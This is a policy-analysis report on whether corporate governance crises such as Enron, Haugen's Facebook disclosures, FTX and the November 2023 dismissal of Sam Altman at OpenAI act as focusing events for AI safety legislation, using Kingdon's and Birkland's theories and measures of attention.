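# Do corporate governance crises act as focusing events for AI safety policy?

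## What a focusing event is and how its effects are measured

In public policy research, a focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare event that reveals actual or possible harm and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. Common examples are earthquakes, oil spills and plane crashes. Governments can deal with only a few problems at once, and political scientists use the concept to explain how a problem that officials had neglected for years can reach the top of their agenda within days. John Kingdon coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition, and most scholars of disaster policy now use his version.

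The theory grew out of research on disasters, and it is unclear how well it applies to a company's internal disputes. AI companies have had several such disputes in public, including the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Some people hoped or feared that these disputes would change AI safety policy, meaning the laws and official rules intended to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Whether they did depends partly on what counts as an effect.

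### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why some issues won the government's attention and others did not. He used the interviews to develop an account of policymaking as three "streams" that run largely independently of one another.

The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the crime rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and from events. The policy stream holds the proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest groups propose ideas and revise them, often for years, until a few look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government, pressure from organised interests, and what politicians take to be the national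 mood.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that most windows close before anyone has used them. They also stress that the proposal usually has to exist before the event, because attention moves on too quickly for officials to notice a problem, commission solutions and pick the best. The proposal's backers, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, keep it ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

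According to the same review, attention to a problem may last only where policymakers already know of a solution. If so, attention may last long after an event partly because somebody had a bill ready, which makes the duration of attention an imperfect measure of the event's own effect.

Kingdon's framework is popular but rather loose. In their guide for researchers, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They repeat a complaint from an earlier review that researchers who apply the framework use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean.

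### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to represent expensive technology driving up the cost of medicine. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that researchers should use the term only for crises and disasters. A crisis happens at an identifiable time and place, whereas advocates try to spread symbols constantly, and a politician's experience is better understood as a motive.

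The definition that Birkland gave in *After Disaster*, his 1997 book, has five parts.

A focusing event is sudden. An earthquake comes with no warning and a hurricane with a few days' notice, whereas a crime rate rises gradually and is therefore an indicator. An event counts as sudden if elected officials, general reporters and the public did not expect it when it happened, even if specialists expect events of that kind, as seismologists expect earthquakes.

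A focusing event is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events lose their power when they become frequent, and he proposes checking this by looking for a hurricane or school shooting that led to less activity in Congress than an earlier one of the same size.

A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so warnings and near misses can also meet this criterion. Somebody then has to persuade others that the future harm is real, which is easy when there are victims and vivid pictures and much harder when there are neither.

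The harm from a focusing event falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest", meaning a group that shares something other than location. Researchers can therefore estimate an event's scope by counting the people it might reasonably affect.

Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials cannot define the problem before others do.

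In the 2019 paper, Birkland also describes focusing events as outside the main actors' control, meaning that none of them can gain an advantage by planning the event. A protest rally does not meet this condition, however many people attend.

An event that meets all these conditions is still only a *potential* focusing event. Birkland insists on the adjective because nobody can know how much an event will focus attention until they have seen what follows. He has argued that two years is long enough to see the effects, though he allows that some come and go faster and others take much longer.

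### From the event to a law

Birkland developed his account by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his account, the event first changes which issues people discuss. Reporters and legislators talk about the problem more, and mostly in unfavourable terms, because extra attention to a policy usually focuses on what has gone wrong with it.

Groups that want change then mobilise, presenting the event as proof that existing policy failed and arguing that their own proposal would have prevented or reduced the damage. Defenders of existing policy try to contain the issue. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how established interest groups and the officials who deal with them normally keep outsiders away by presenting a matter as already solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else to bother with. This becomes difficult after an event, but the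 defenders need only hold out until the pressure to "do something" eases and people begin to notice what the remedies would cost.

This contest may or may not produce a law. If it does, the law's content depends heavily on what the legislature has the power to do. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that the press and Congress discussed a wide range of causes, including guns, video games, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress enacted harsher penalties and funding for school security, which it could pass without a constitutional fight or a fight with the gun lobby.

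Birkland's best-known comparison is between the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He looked at who testified before congressional committees and how they talked. After the spill, members of environmental groups testified more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided tying it to the Exxon Valdez. They had good reason to, since the tanker had polluted a coast that Americans thought of as pristine wilderness, and television had shown the oiled birds and sea mammals. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

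At Three Mile Island, a reactor lost its coolant and some of its fuel melted. By all accounts the accident killed nobody, and it did no visible damage. The nuclear industry was much more ready to appear before Congress than the oil industry would later be. Its witnesses argued that the plant's layers of backup systems had held, so the accident showed that the safety design worked. Birkland explains this by arguing that the politics of nuclear power had already polarised by the late 1970s, and that the harm was ambiguous enough for the industry to interpret the accident as a success.

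The partial meltdown was arguably the more alarming of the two accidents, but it left more room for argument because most of the harm it revealed was only potential. An AI company whose crisis has injured nobody is in much the same position as the nuclear industry was then. The analogy has limits, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of this research, cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy domains.

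### Ambiguity, pandemics and fading interest

Birkland now considers his original account too mechanical. He had assumed that an event brings new information, which narrows the argument about causes. In the 2019 paper he argues that an event often produces many explanations at first, and that their number shrinks only later, as people discover which remedies are politically impossible.

Birkland's main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers exploited two fairly simple weaknesses, in passenger screening and in cockpit doors. The debate on aviation security that followed covered much more, including bomb detection and controls on airport workers, and most of the ideas predated the attacks. Birkland concludes that big events become symbols, and each side gives them the meaning that suits it. This conclusion restores some of what he had removed from Kingdon's definition.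 He does not think ambiguity is always an obstacle, because a law that people can support for different reasons may be easier to pass.

The other refinement concerns events that last. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, checks COVID-19 against his criteria for a focusing event. The pandemic failed most of them. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, since about a month passed between its identification in China and the first reported American case. It was also global, while the definition requires a concentrated area, and health officials knew of it before the public did.

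Yet it swamped the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* (the record of what members say on the floor of Congress) and in the *New York Times*, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more newspaper stories. For the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004 the corresponding figures were 16 and 32 percent. (Statistical models of this type normally work on a logarithmic scale, where the coefficient behind the 70 percent, 0.706, would mean roughly a doubling. The COVID-19 percentages are therefore probably too low.)

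Congress also passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020. Nearly all funded relief, testing or care, and none changed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. An event can therefore draw heavy attention and lead to many new laws but very little reform.

DeLeo and colleagues propose placing events and indicators on a continuum, according to how fast the signs of a problem accumulate and how long the effects last. They cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, but an accumulation of events did. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a more recent article, differs from them on the pandemic and calls COVID-19 a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is largely about whether the term describes an event's characteristics or its effects. The idea of accumulation may be the useful part for AI, since a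 series of resignations from one company could open a policy window that a single resignation could not.

Public attention to a problem usually fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages: a problem exists but few people care; the public discovers it with alarm and believes it can be fixed; people realise what fixing it would cost; interest gradually declines; and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage, in which other concerns have replaced it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of government organisations and found that activity peaked during or immediately after the peak in concern. So a government that is going to respond should usually show signs of it early. Unlike Downs, Birkland holds that an event can leave lasting institutions after interest has gone, as the Exxon Valdez spill did.

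### Does a boardroom crisis qualify?

This report distinguishes three kinds of AI event. A governance crisis is a public conflict over who controls an AI company, or over whether its own people trust its conduct. The strict definition covers only boards and top executives, while the wide one also includes dissenting staff. In a harm incident, an AI system injures, wrongs or intrudes on someone outside the company. A capability announcement is a company's disclosure that a model can do something newly dangerous, when no harm has occurred.

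Suppose the board of a leading AI company dismisses its chief executive without warning. The event is sudden and rare, although governance crises in the wide sense are less rare because they include employee resignations, which are more common than dismissals of chief executives. If the company announces the dismissal publicly, legislators and the public learn of it at the same time, even if a few investors heard earlier.

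Concentration is harder to judge. Birkland writes that the "place" of an event can be an organisation, and that crises, unlike natural disasters, often arise inside one. The company's staff, investors and customers form a definable community of interest. But an unsafe AI system could harm almost anybody, and the people at risk may not see themselves as a group with a stake in how the company is governed.

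Governance crises also only partly meet the test of being unplanned. A board plans a dismissal, but usually for its own reasons, and campaigners for AI laws cannot schedule one. An employee who resigns with an open letter the week before a vote is closer to holding a rally. The employee's warning may still be true, but its timing may reflect the political calendar, in which case attention to the issue could already have been rising.

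Harm is the most doubtful criterion. Corporate scandals such as Enron's had identifiable victims, who lost their savings or jobs. Dismissing a chief executive may frighten investors and staff, but that is not evidence about AI safety. To count as a focusing event for AI safety, the crisis has to meet the second half of the criterion by revealing possible future harm. The argument would be roughly that the dispute shows the company's internal checks are weak, that a company with weak checks may release a dangerous system, and that such a system may hurt people. An opponent can attack any of these steps. The dispute may have been about money or personalities, and if the board keeps its reasons confidential, outsiders cannot tell. The company's defenders can also borrow the argument from Three Mile Island and say that a board willing to remove a chief executive is a safeguard that works.

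A boardroom crisis therefore looks like a potential focusing event, though the case that it causes harm is weak. In some ways it resembles the CAT scanner, Kingdon's example of a symbol, more than an oil spill. Kingdon thought that symbols reinforce a suspicion people already hold and seldom put an issue on the agenda by themselves. If governance crises work this way, a testable prediction is that they will matter most in a legislature where members already worry about AI and already have a bill, and will have little effect elsewhere.

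Harm incidents meet the harm criterion by definition but can fail others. For example, an injury may become public only months later, when a family sues, which makes it neither sudden nor simultaneous in Birkland's sense. Capability announcements are sudden and public, but the company chooses the timing and wording, and the harm is all in the future.

Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025), a study of 3.8 million tweets about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, treats the launch as a focusing event. That is reasonable as a description of public attention, but a product launch fails to meet two of Birkland's criteria, since the company plans it and it need not reveal any harm.

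### Four outcomes

"Had an impact" can mean several things, and four of them need separate measures.

News coverage is the number of stories or mentions in a fixed set of outlets over a fixed period. DeLeo and colleagues searched only headlines and opening paragraphs, which leaves out most passing references. The choice of search terms matters even more for a governance crisis, because a thousand articles about who will run a company may contain very little about AI safety. Counting mentions of the company's name can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from counting safety terms.

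Legislative attention is countable activity in a legislature, such as hearings, letters, speeches and bills introduced. Some of these take more effort than others. A member can sign a letter or introduce a bill that has no prospect of passing, whereas a hearing takes up a committee's time. Quarterly totals like those in the pandemic study suit a crisis that lasts for months but are too coarse for a boardroom fight that ends within a week.

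People often confuse concern about an issue with its salience, which is how highly the public ranks it against other issues. Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them a great deal and still rank it below prices, health care and crime. Politicians have reason to care more about salience than about concern. A change in who is speaking can also look like a change in opinion. Discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical over the first two months, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues trace the shift mainly to sceptics who joined late and find that early enthusiasts mostly had not changed their minds. Measuring how an event affects opinion therefore requires comparable samples from before and after it, which social media posts do not provide.

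Binding action is a law, an order, a fine or an enforceable settlement. Statements, draft bills and voluntary pledges do not count, however prominent. Binding action is the slowest of the four outcomes, and Birkland's two-year span is a useful guide to how long to wait for it. For the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, that span ended in November 2025. For events in the summer of 2026, it runs until the summer of 2028, so the absence of a law in December 2026 is weaker evidence that they had no effect.

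### The half-life of attention

How long attention lasts is a separate matter from how high it rises. One convenient measure is its half-life, the time in which attention above its normal level falls by half. Let B be the normal weekly number of mentions before the event, A₀ the number in the peak week, and Aₜ the number t weeks later. If the excess over B shrinks by the same proportion every week, then

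H = t × ln 2 ÷ ln((A₀ − B) ÷ (Aₜ − B))

where H is the half-life in weeks and ln is the natural logarithm.

In an invented example, weekly mentions of a topic fall from 400 to 100 in four weeks, and the normal level is 50. The excess over the normal level falls from 350 to 50, a factor of seven. The natural logarithms of 2 and 7 are about 0.693 and 1.946, so the half-life H is 4 × 0.693 ÷ 1.946, or about 1.4 weeks.

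Subtracting the normal level matters. Without it, mentions fall to a quarter of their peak in four weeks, which is two halvings, so the half-life is 2 weeks. The choice of B also matters. With a normal level of 80 instead of 50, the excess falls from 320 to 20 and the half-life is exactly one week. Any "normal" level is debatable because coverage of AI has grown for years, so a half-life means little unless the period used to calculate B is reported with it.

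The formula does not work in two cases. If mentions fall to B or below, the logarithm is undefined, and one can say only that the excess has gone. If mentions settle at a new, higher level, they are no longer decaying towards B. The second case may matter more politically, because a small permanent rise can keep an issue under discussion between crises, so studies should report the new level alongside the half-life.

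### Three checks on cause

A law that follows a crisis has not necessarily followed *from* it. Three checks help, although none of them settles the matter alone.

One way to measure a focusing event's effect is to compare the same indicator before and after the event, over a period long enough to show a trend. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose history of the American nuclear industry Birkland draws on, found that the policy system that had promoted nuclear power collapsed by 1974. New civilian plants were "for all practical purposes, dead" five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe killed the industry. Someone who began counting in 1979 would have attributed to the accident a decline that was already well under way. Similarly, if the number of AI bills was already rising before a chief executive lost his job, someone who began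 counting then could wrongly attribute the rise to his removal.

Another check is to look for competing events. Letters containing anthrax began to circulate in the United States within weeks of September 11, and the two together unsettled people more than either would have alone. Kingdon found something similar in his transport interviews, where every mention of an aviation accident came in 1979, soon after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. When a resignation and a harm incident fall in the same month, either event or both together may have caused a rise in hearings. Legislators sometimes name the event that troubles them, which helps separate the effects, but in some cases they can't be separated.

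The last check is whether the proposal existed before the crisis. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and by Birkland's account many if not most of its provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later, so its findings cannot have shaped the act. A crisis can still affect an older proposal. Kingdon's theory predicts that proposals will predate the crisis, and the Exxon Valdez spill mattered because it freed legislation that was stuck. Evidence of an effect would be a change in a bill's progress, such as a vote that leaders had refused to schedule, sponsors who had previously held back, or an amendment that addresses the weakness the crisis exposed. After a boardroom crisis, such an amendment might protect employees who report safety problems. If the bill's text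 and timetable are the same as they were the month before, the crisis probably had little effect on it.

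## Corporate scandals and lawmaking before AI

Congress responded to corporate governance failures long before any occurred at an AI company. Three cases are useful for comparison: the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the internal documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Congress passed a major law within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. Five years after Haugen's testimony, it had not passed the main bill that followed. After FTX collapsed, it passed a narrow crypto law that the industry wanted.

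### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Executives had hidden debts in partnerships, and the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Shareholders lost their investments. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and many also lost retirement savings held in Enron stock.

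Congress reacted quickly. A House committee held its first hearing on Enron that month, and ten committees eventually held more than forty. These counts come from *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), which is a critique of the resulting law but also a detailed history of how it passed. Republicans, who controlled the House, introduced a bill on February 14, 2002, that called for a new regulator of auditors. The House passed it 334 to 90 on April 24, after one day of debate.

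The Senate took longer. Democrats controlled it by one vote and wanted a stricter law. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, needed until the end of May to write a bill that all the committee's Democrats would accept. He then had to win over Mike Enzi, a Republican who was sponsoring a rival bill and was the Senate's only certified public accountant. Enzi supported the bill once it let up to two accountants sit on the new regulator's board. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, filed 77 of the 123 proposed amendments, most of them at the last minute.

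The committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4, but by then the urgency had gone. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, could only try to schedule a vote after the August recess. In early June, opponents were telling the *New York Times* that Enron was already no longer moving anyone to act.

On June 26, news broke that WorldCom, a large telephone company, had hidden about $3.8 billion of expenses. Daschle moved the vote up to July and predicted 80 votes in favour. Gramm, who had thought the bill was dead, stopped trying to keep it off the floor. The Senate began its debate on July 8 and passed the bill unanimously a week later. President George W. Bush signed it as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy and 34 days after the news about WorldCom.

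Enron alone did not produce a law, partly because opponents could treat it as one crooked company. That became much harder to argue after WorldCom, particularly since frauds at Adelphia, Tyco and Global Crossing had come to light in between. WorldCom had also used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The accounting profession had backed the milder House bill, but its lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit", according to a trade paper that Romano cites. The Senate also had a finished bill by then. If the WorldCom news had come in January, Democrats would still have been arguing about what the bill should contain.

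The bill's timetable changed within days, which is unusually good evidence that an event affected a law. Jon Corzine, a Democrat on the Banking Committee, said at the time that the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals. Congress was also under other pressure. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost more than a third of its value in the year to July 23, 2002, and several senators cited the falling market as a reason to act. Congressional elections were due in November. Romano reports that the main television networks' evening news carried 471 stories on corporate scandals between January and July, up from 52 in the same months of 2001, and that over 80 percent of the 2002 stories presented the government as the source of a remedy.

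Congress might well have passed some law without WorldCom, since the House had already voted for one, but it would probably have come later and been weaker. In April the House had voted 219 to 202 against a Democratic alternative that would have made executives certify their companies' accounts. The final act included that requirement.

### The dispute over Sarbanes-Oxley

Romano, a law professor at Yale, objects mainly to four provisions of the act. They require a company's audit committee to consist of independent directors, stop accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, ban company loans to executives, and make executives certify the accounts. She reviews the research in accounting and finance and concludes that these rules were unlikely to benefit investors.

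She also finds that Congress hardly discussed most of them. Fifty-three senators spoke in the July debate, but only eight mentioned independent audit committees and only six mentioned loans to executives. The ban on loans began as a requirement to disclose them. Two senators turned it into a ban with a floor amendment, which the Senate adopted without debate.

Some of the ideas predated the scandals. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, the Democrat who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, tried to restrict auditors' consulting work. The accounting firms defeated him with support from both parties. Less than two years later, Senate Democrats put much of his plan into their bill. Romano's most extreme example is the campaign finance law of 2002, which had stalled before Enron collapsed. Its supporters used Enron's political donations to revive it, although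 nobody alleged that the donations were connected to the bankruptcy.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, and Romano cites him. She objects that the process leaves no time to check whether a ready-made proposal works. Mistakes can also be expensive and hard to undo. In one sample, the cash that medium-sized companies paid their outside directors rose from $21,688 to $40,783 between 2001 and 2004. Stock exchanges and regulators can revise their own rules fairly easily, but only Congress can amend a statute.

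Her argument is weaker because much of the research she cites was not available to Congress in 2002, as she partly concedes. She maintains that enough research on audit committees and consulting already existed to make legislators hesitate, so her charge that they ignored the evidence is stronger for those two provisions than for the others.

The act's defenders focus instead on its auditing reforms. Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, argues that the act's main purpose was to fix auditing, which most people agreed had been working badly and getting worse. He considers the new auditing regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the most important and most promising part of the act, and he expects the act to bring a net benefit in the long run. Romano's article explicitly excludes the board from its analysis, so she could be right about the four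 provisions and Coates could be right about the act as a whole.

Scholars disagree less about how Congress behaved. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, defends the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and sees improvements in corporate governance, but accepts that the drafting was uneven and that Congress skipped some of the usual vetting. The economist Oliver Hart (2009) goes further in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*. He argues that regulation often comes from the public's need for action in a crisis rather than from sound principles, and cites the act as an example.

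Later evidence has not settled whether the act was worth its cost. Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School reviewed more than 120 studies. They found that many of the dire consequences critics had predicted did not appear, but that an overall benefit was also hard to show, according to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014). In the review itself, *SOX After Ten Years* (2014), they describe the act as largely intact and a full cost-benefit analysis of financial regulation as not yet feasible.

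Scandals of this kind also tend to expose a lack of protection for whistleblowers. An amendment from the Senate Judiciary Committee added that protection to Sarbanes-Oxley, along with tougher criminal penalties and more time for investors to sue.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen's case is the closest precedent for an insider's warning about an AI company. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. In some of the documents, Facebook's researchers reported that its Instagram app made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen revealed her name on television on October 3 and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later.

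The people at risk were children and teenagers, who have sympathetic parents in every congressional district. But nobody could count the injuries the way they could count lost savings. Facebook replied that the press had misrepresented its research and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. Haugen had documents, so legislators could quote the company's own staff instead of relying on her opinion.

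Members of Congress already had many ideas about social media, but no bill had broad support. In February 2022, four months after the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would give social media platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, so the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

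In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House's revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved his version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

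Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes opposition from the technology industry and free-speech advocates. It also describes members of both chambers who treat the duty of care as a red line. Other members have moved on to different remedies. Erin Houchin, a House Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, have proposed banning social media accounts for anyone under 16. This was the situation in October 2026, five years after Haugen's testimony.

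A second insider, former Facebook engineering director Arturo Béjar, told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that he had warned executives about harm to teenagers on Instagram. Two months later, at another Senate hearing, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to parents who blamed social media for the deaths of their children. These events may have helped the bill pass the Senate in July 2024, but they did not get it through the House, which suggests that a second event helps most when only one obstacle remains.

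Haugen also testified that autumn in London and Brussels, where legislators already had draft laws. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, about a year after her disclosures, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. Both laws require platforms to address risks to children. The contrast with Congress fits the idea that an insider's warning matters most where a bill has already been drafted. It does not show that she caused either law, because the EU's draft dated from December 2020 and Britain's from May 2021, and both governments were already determined to legislate.

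### FTX

FTX, based in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits, and when customers rushed to withdraw their money, about $8 billion was missing. The collapse was clearly a governance failure, because the company had hardly any working board or financial controls. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their holdings on the day of the filing, but customers waited years and missed a large rise in crypto prices.

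Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings in December 2022. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the day before he was due to testify at one, and in March 2024 an American judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors did not need a new crypto law to convict him, since taking customers' money was already fraud.

A proposal was ready when FTX collapsed, but Bankman-Fried was one of its best-known supporters. He had spent much of 2022 lobbying for the Senate bill, which would have put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency than the SEC, in charge of much of the crypto market. The bill made no further progress after the collapse, which suggests that a scandal can block a pending proposal as well as revive one.

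For the next two years, the federal response came mostly from the SEC, which was already taking a hard line. In 2023 it sued the large exchanges Coinbase and Binance. Crypto companies responded by spending more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. Donald Trump won the presidency with the industry's support, and the SEC reversed its approach under a chairman who had advised crypto businesses.

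In July 2025, 32 months after FTX's bankruptcy, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar). The crypto industry had lobbied for the act, and it does not set rules for exchanges like FTX.

A broader bill, the Clarity Act, passed the House that same month. It would split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share, much as Bankman-Fried's favoured bill would have. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) says the Clarity Act had topped the industry's wish list for years. Ryan VanGrack, the vice chair of Coinbase, argued that tens of millions of Americans hold crypto without clear oversight and that even people who hate it should want rules for it. Critics replied that the bill's rules were too lenient and that the industry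 had picked the weaker regulator.

The critics have blocked the bill for now. It failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026, because Democrats opposed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its prospects look worse after that because Democrats won the midterm elections (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*).

By then more than four years will have passed since FTX collapsed. The industry's election spending and the change of president explain the two bills' progress better than the scandal does, and both bills gave companies the legal recognition they wanted. It would be a stretch to call either bill a response to FTX. Someone who only counted the laws passed after the collapse might wrongly conclude that the scandal had led Congress to crack down.

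### Measurable losses and famous cases

Enron and FTX both caused financial losses that courts and accountants could measure. A boardroom dispute at an AI company usually causes outsiders no measurable loss, so it would be unwise to expect Congress to move as fast as it did in 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley passed that year after large losses, in a falling market, with an election approaching and a bill already written, and its pace was probably close to the fastest possible for major federal legislation of this kind.

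Losses alone do not explain the speed, however, because FTX's customers lost billions and no comparable law followed. Who was hurt probably also mattered. Falling share prices in 2002 hurt people with retirement accounts all over the United States, whereas FTX's main exchange served mostly foreign customers, and many people who had never bought crypto blamed the buyers for their losses. In Birkland's terms, the community of interest around FTX was narrower and had less influence in Congress.

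The Facebook case has more in common with an AI governance crisis, because the harm was disputed and outsiders depended on an insider to learn what the company knew. It suggests that documents and sympathetic victims can produce hearings within weeks and a bill within months, but that the bill can then stall for a very long time. It is only one case, however, and it differs from most AI disputes because Haugen was describing effects on teenagers who were already using the product. Someone who resigns over a future danger has a harder argument to make.

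The ways these scandals affected bills carry over better to AI. The WorldCom scandal weakened the lobby that had been resisting a finished bill, and FTX's collapse discredited a bill by discrediting its champion. Neither effect depends on financial losses as such, and both could follow a governance crisis at an AI company.

Estimates based on famous scandals are also likely to exaggerate the effect of scandals on lawmaking. People remember Enron partly because a famous law followed it, while scandals that led to nothing tend to drop out of the discussion. Including the Facebook and FTX cases corrects for this a little, since Congress has passed neither of the main bills, but both cases drew far more attention than most corporate misconduct.

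The history of financial regulation can mislead in the same way, because new laws followed stock market declines but declines did not reliably lead to new laws. Romano cites the legal historian Stuart Banner, who found that in Britain and the United States in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, new securities regulation came only after stock market declines, but some declines led to no new regulation. In October 1987, the American stock market had its largest one-day fall up to that time. The SEC tried to use the crash to gain the authority over financial derivatives that it had wanted for years, but Congress did not grant it.

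Romano notes that the 1987 crash, unlike the one in 2002, did not coincide with revelations of corporate misconduct. But a law can follow a downturn without a scandal, and she points out that Congress regulated futures trading in 1921 after a farm recession that involved none. She concludes that financial turmoil is necessary for new market regulation but not sufficient. A handful of well-known laws is weak evidence that it is necessary. A fairer test would take a list of crises chosen without regard to what followed and count how many led to a law.

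## The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The crisis mattered to governments mainly because Altman had spent months telling them that the board's power to fire him was a reason to trust the company. Unlike the collapses of Enron and FTX, it did not wipe out anyone's savings.

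### Why the board was a reassurance

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a commercial arm four years later to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described the arrangement to a Judiciary subcommittee. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work) safely and for everyone's benefit. Contracts capped what investors could earn. Most directors were independent and held no shares. Microsoft had agreed to invest billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, and the nonprofit kept the right to govern any AGI.

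Altman held no shares, which weakened his position with the board (Fortune, 2023). "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, a Wired article from the week of the crisis, describes how he toured the world that year, warning governments about the dangers of AI and presenting OpenAI's structure as a safeguard against reckless development.

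Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in an interview with Axios (2023) that a company's promise to behave responsibly has little credibility if the company loses nothing by breaking it. The promise is more credible if a board can remove the chief executive for breaking it. Murdick's centre had published a paper on such "costly signals" in October 2023, co-written by Helen Toner, an OpenAI director. The press reported that the paper had caused friction between Altman and the board.

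Altman had also asked Congress to regulate companies like his, so he was not offering the board as a substitute for law. But the United States had no law on the safety of advanced AI, so the board was arguably the strongest check on OpenAI that he could point to. It was a check only if the directors could use their power without having their decision reversed.

### The five days and the board's reasons

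Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Toner, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everyone else.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. By Monday the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. That day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his vote, signed it too. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry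 Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat.

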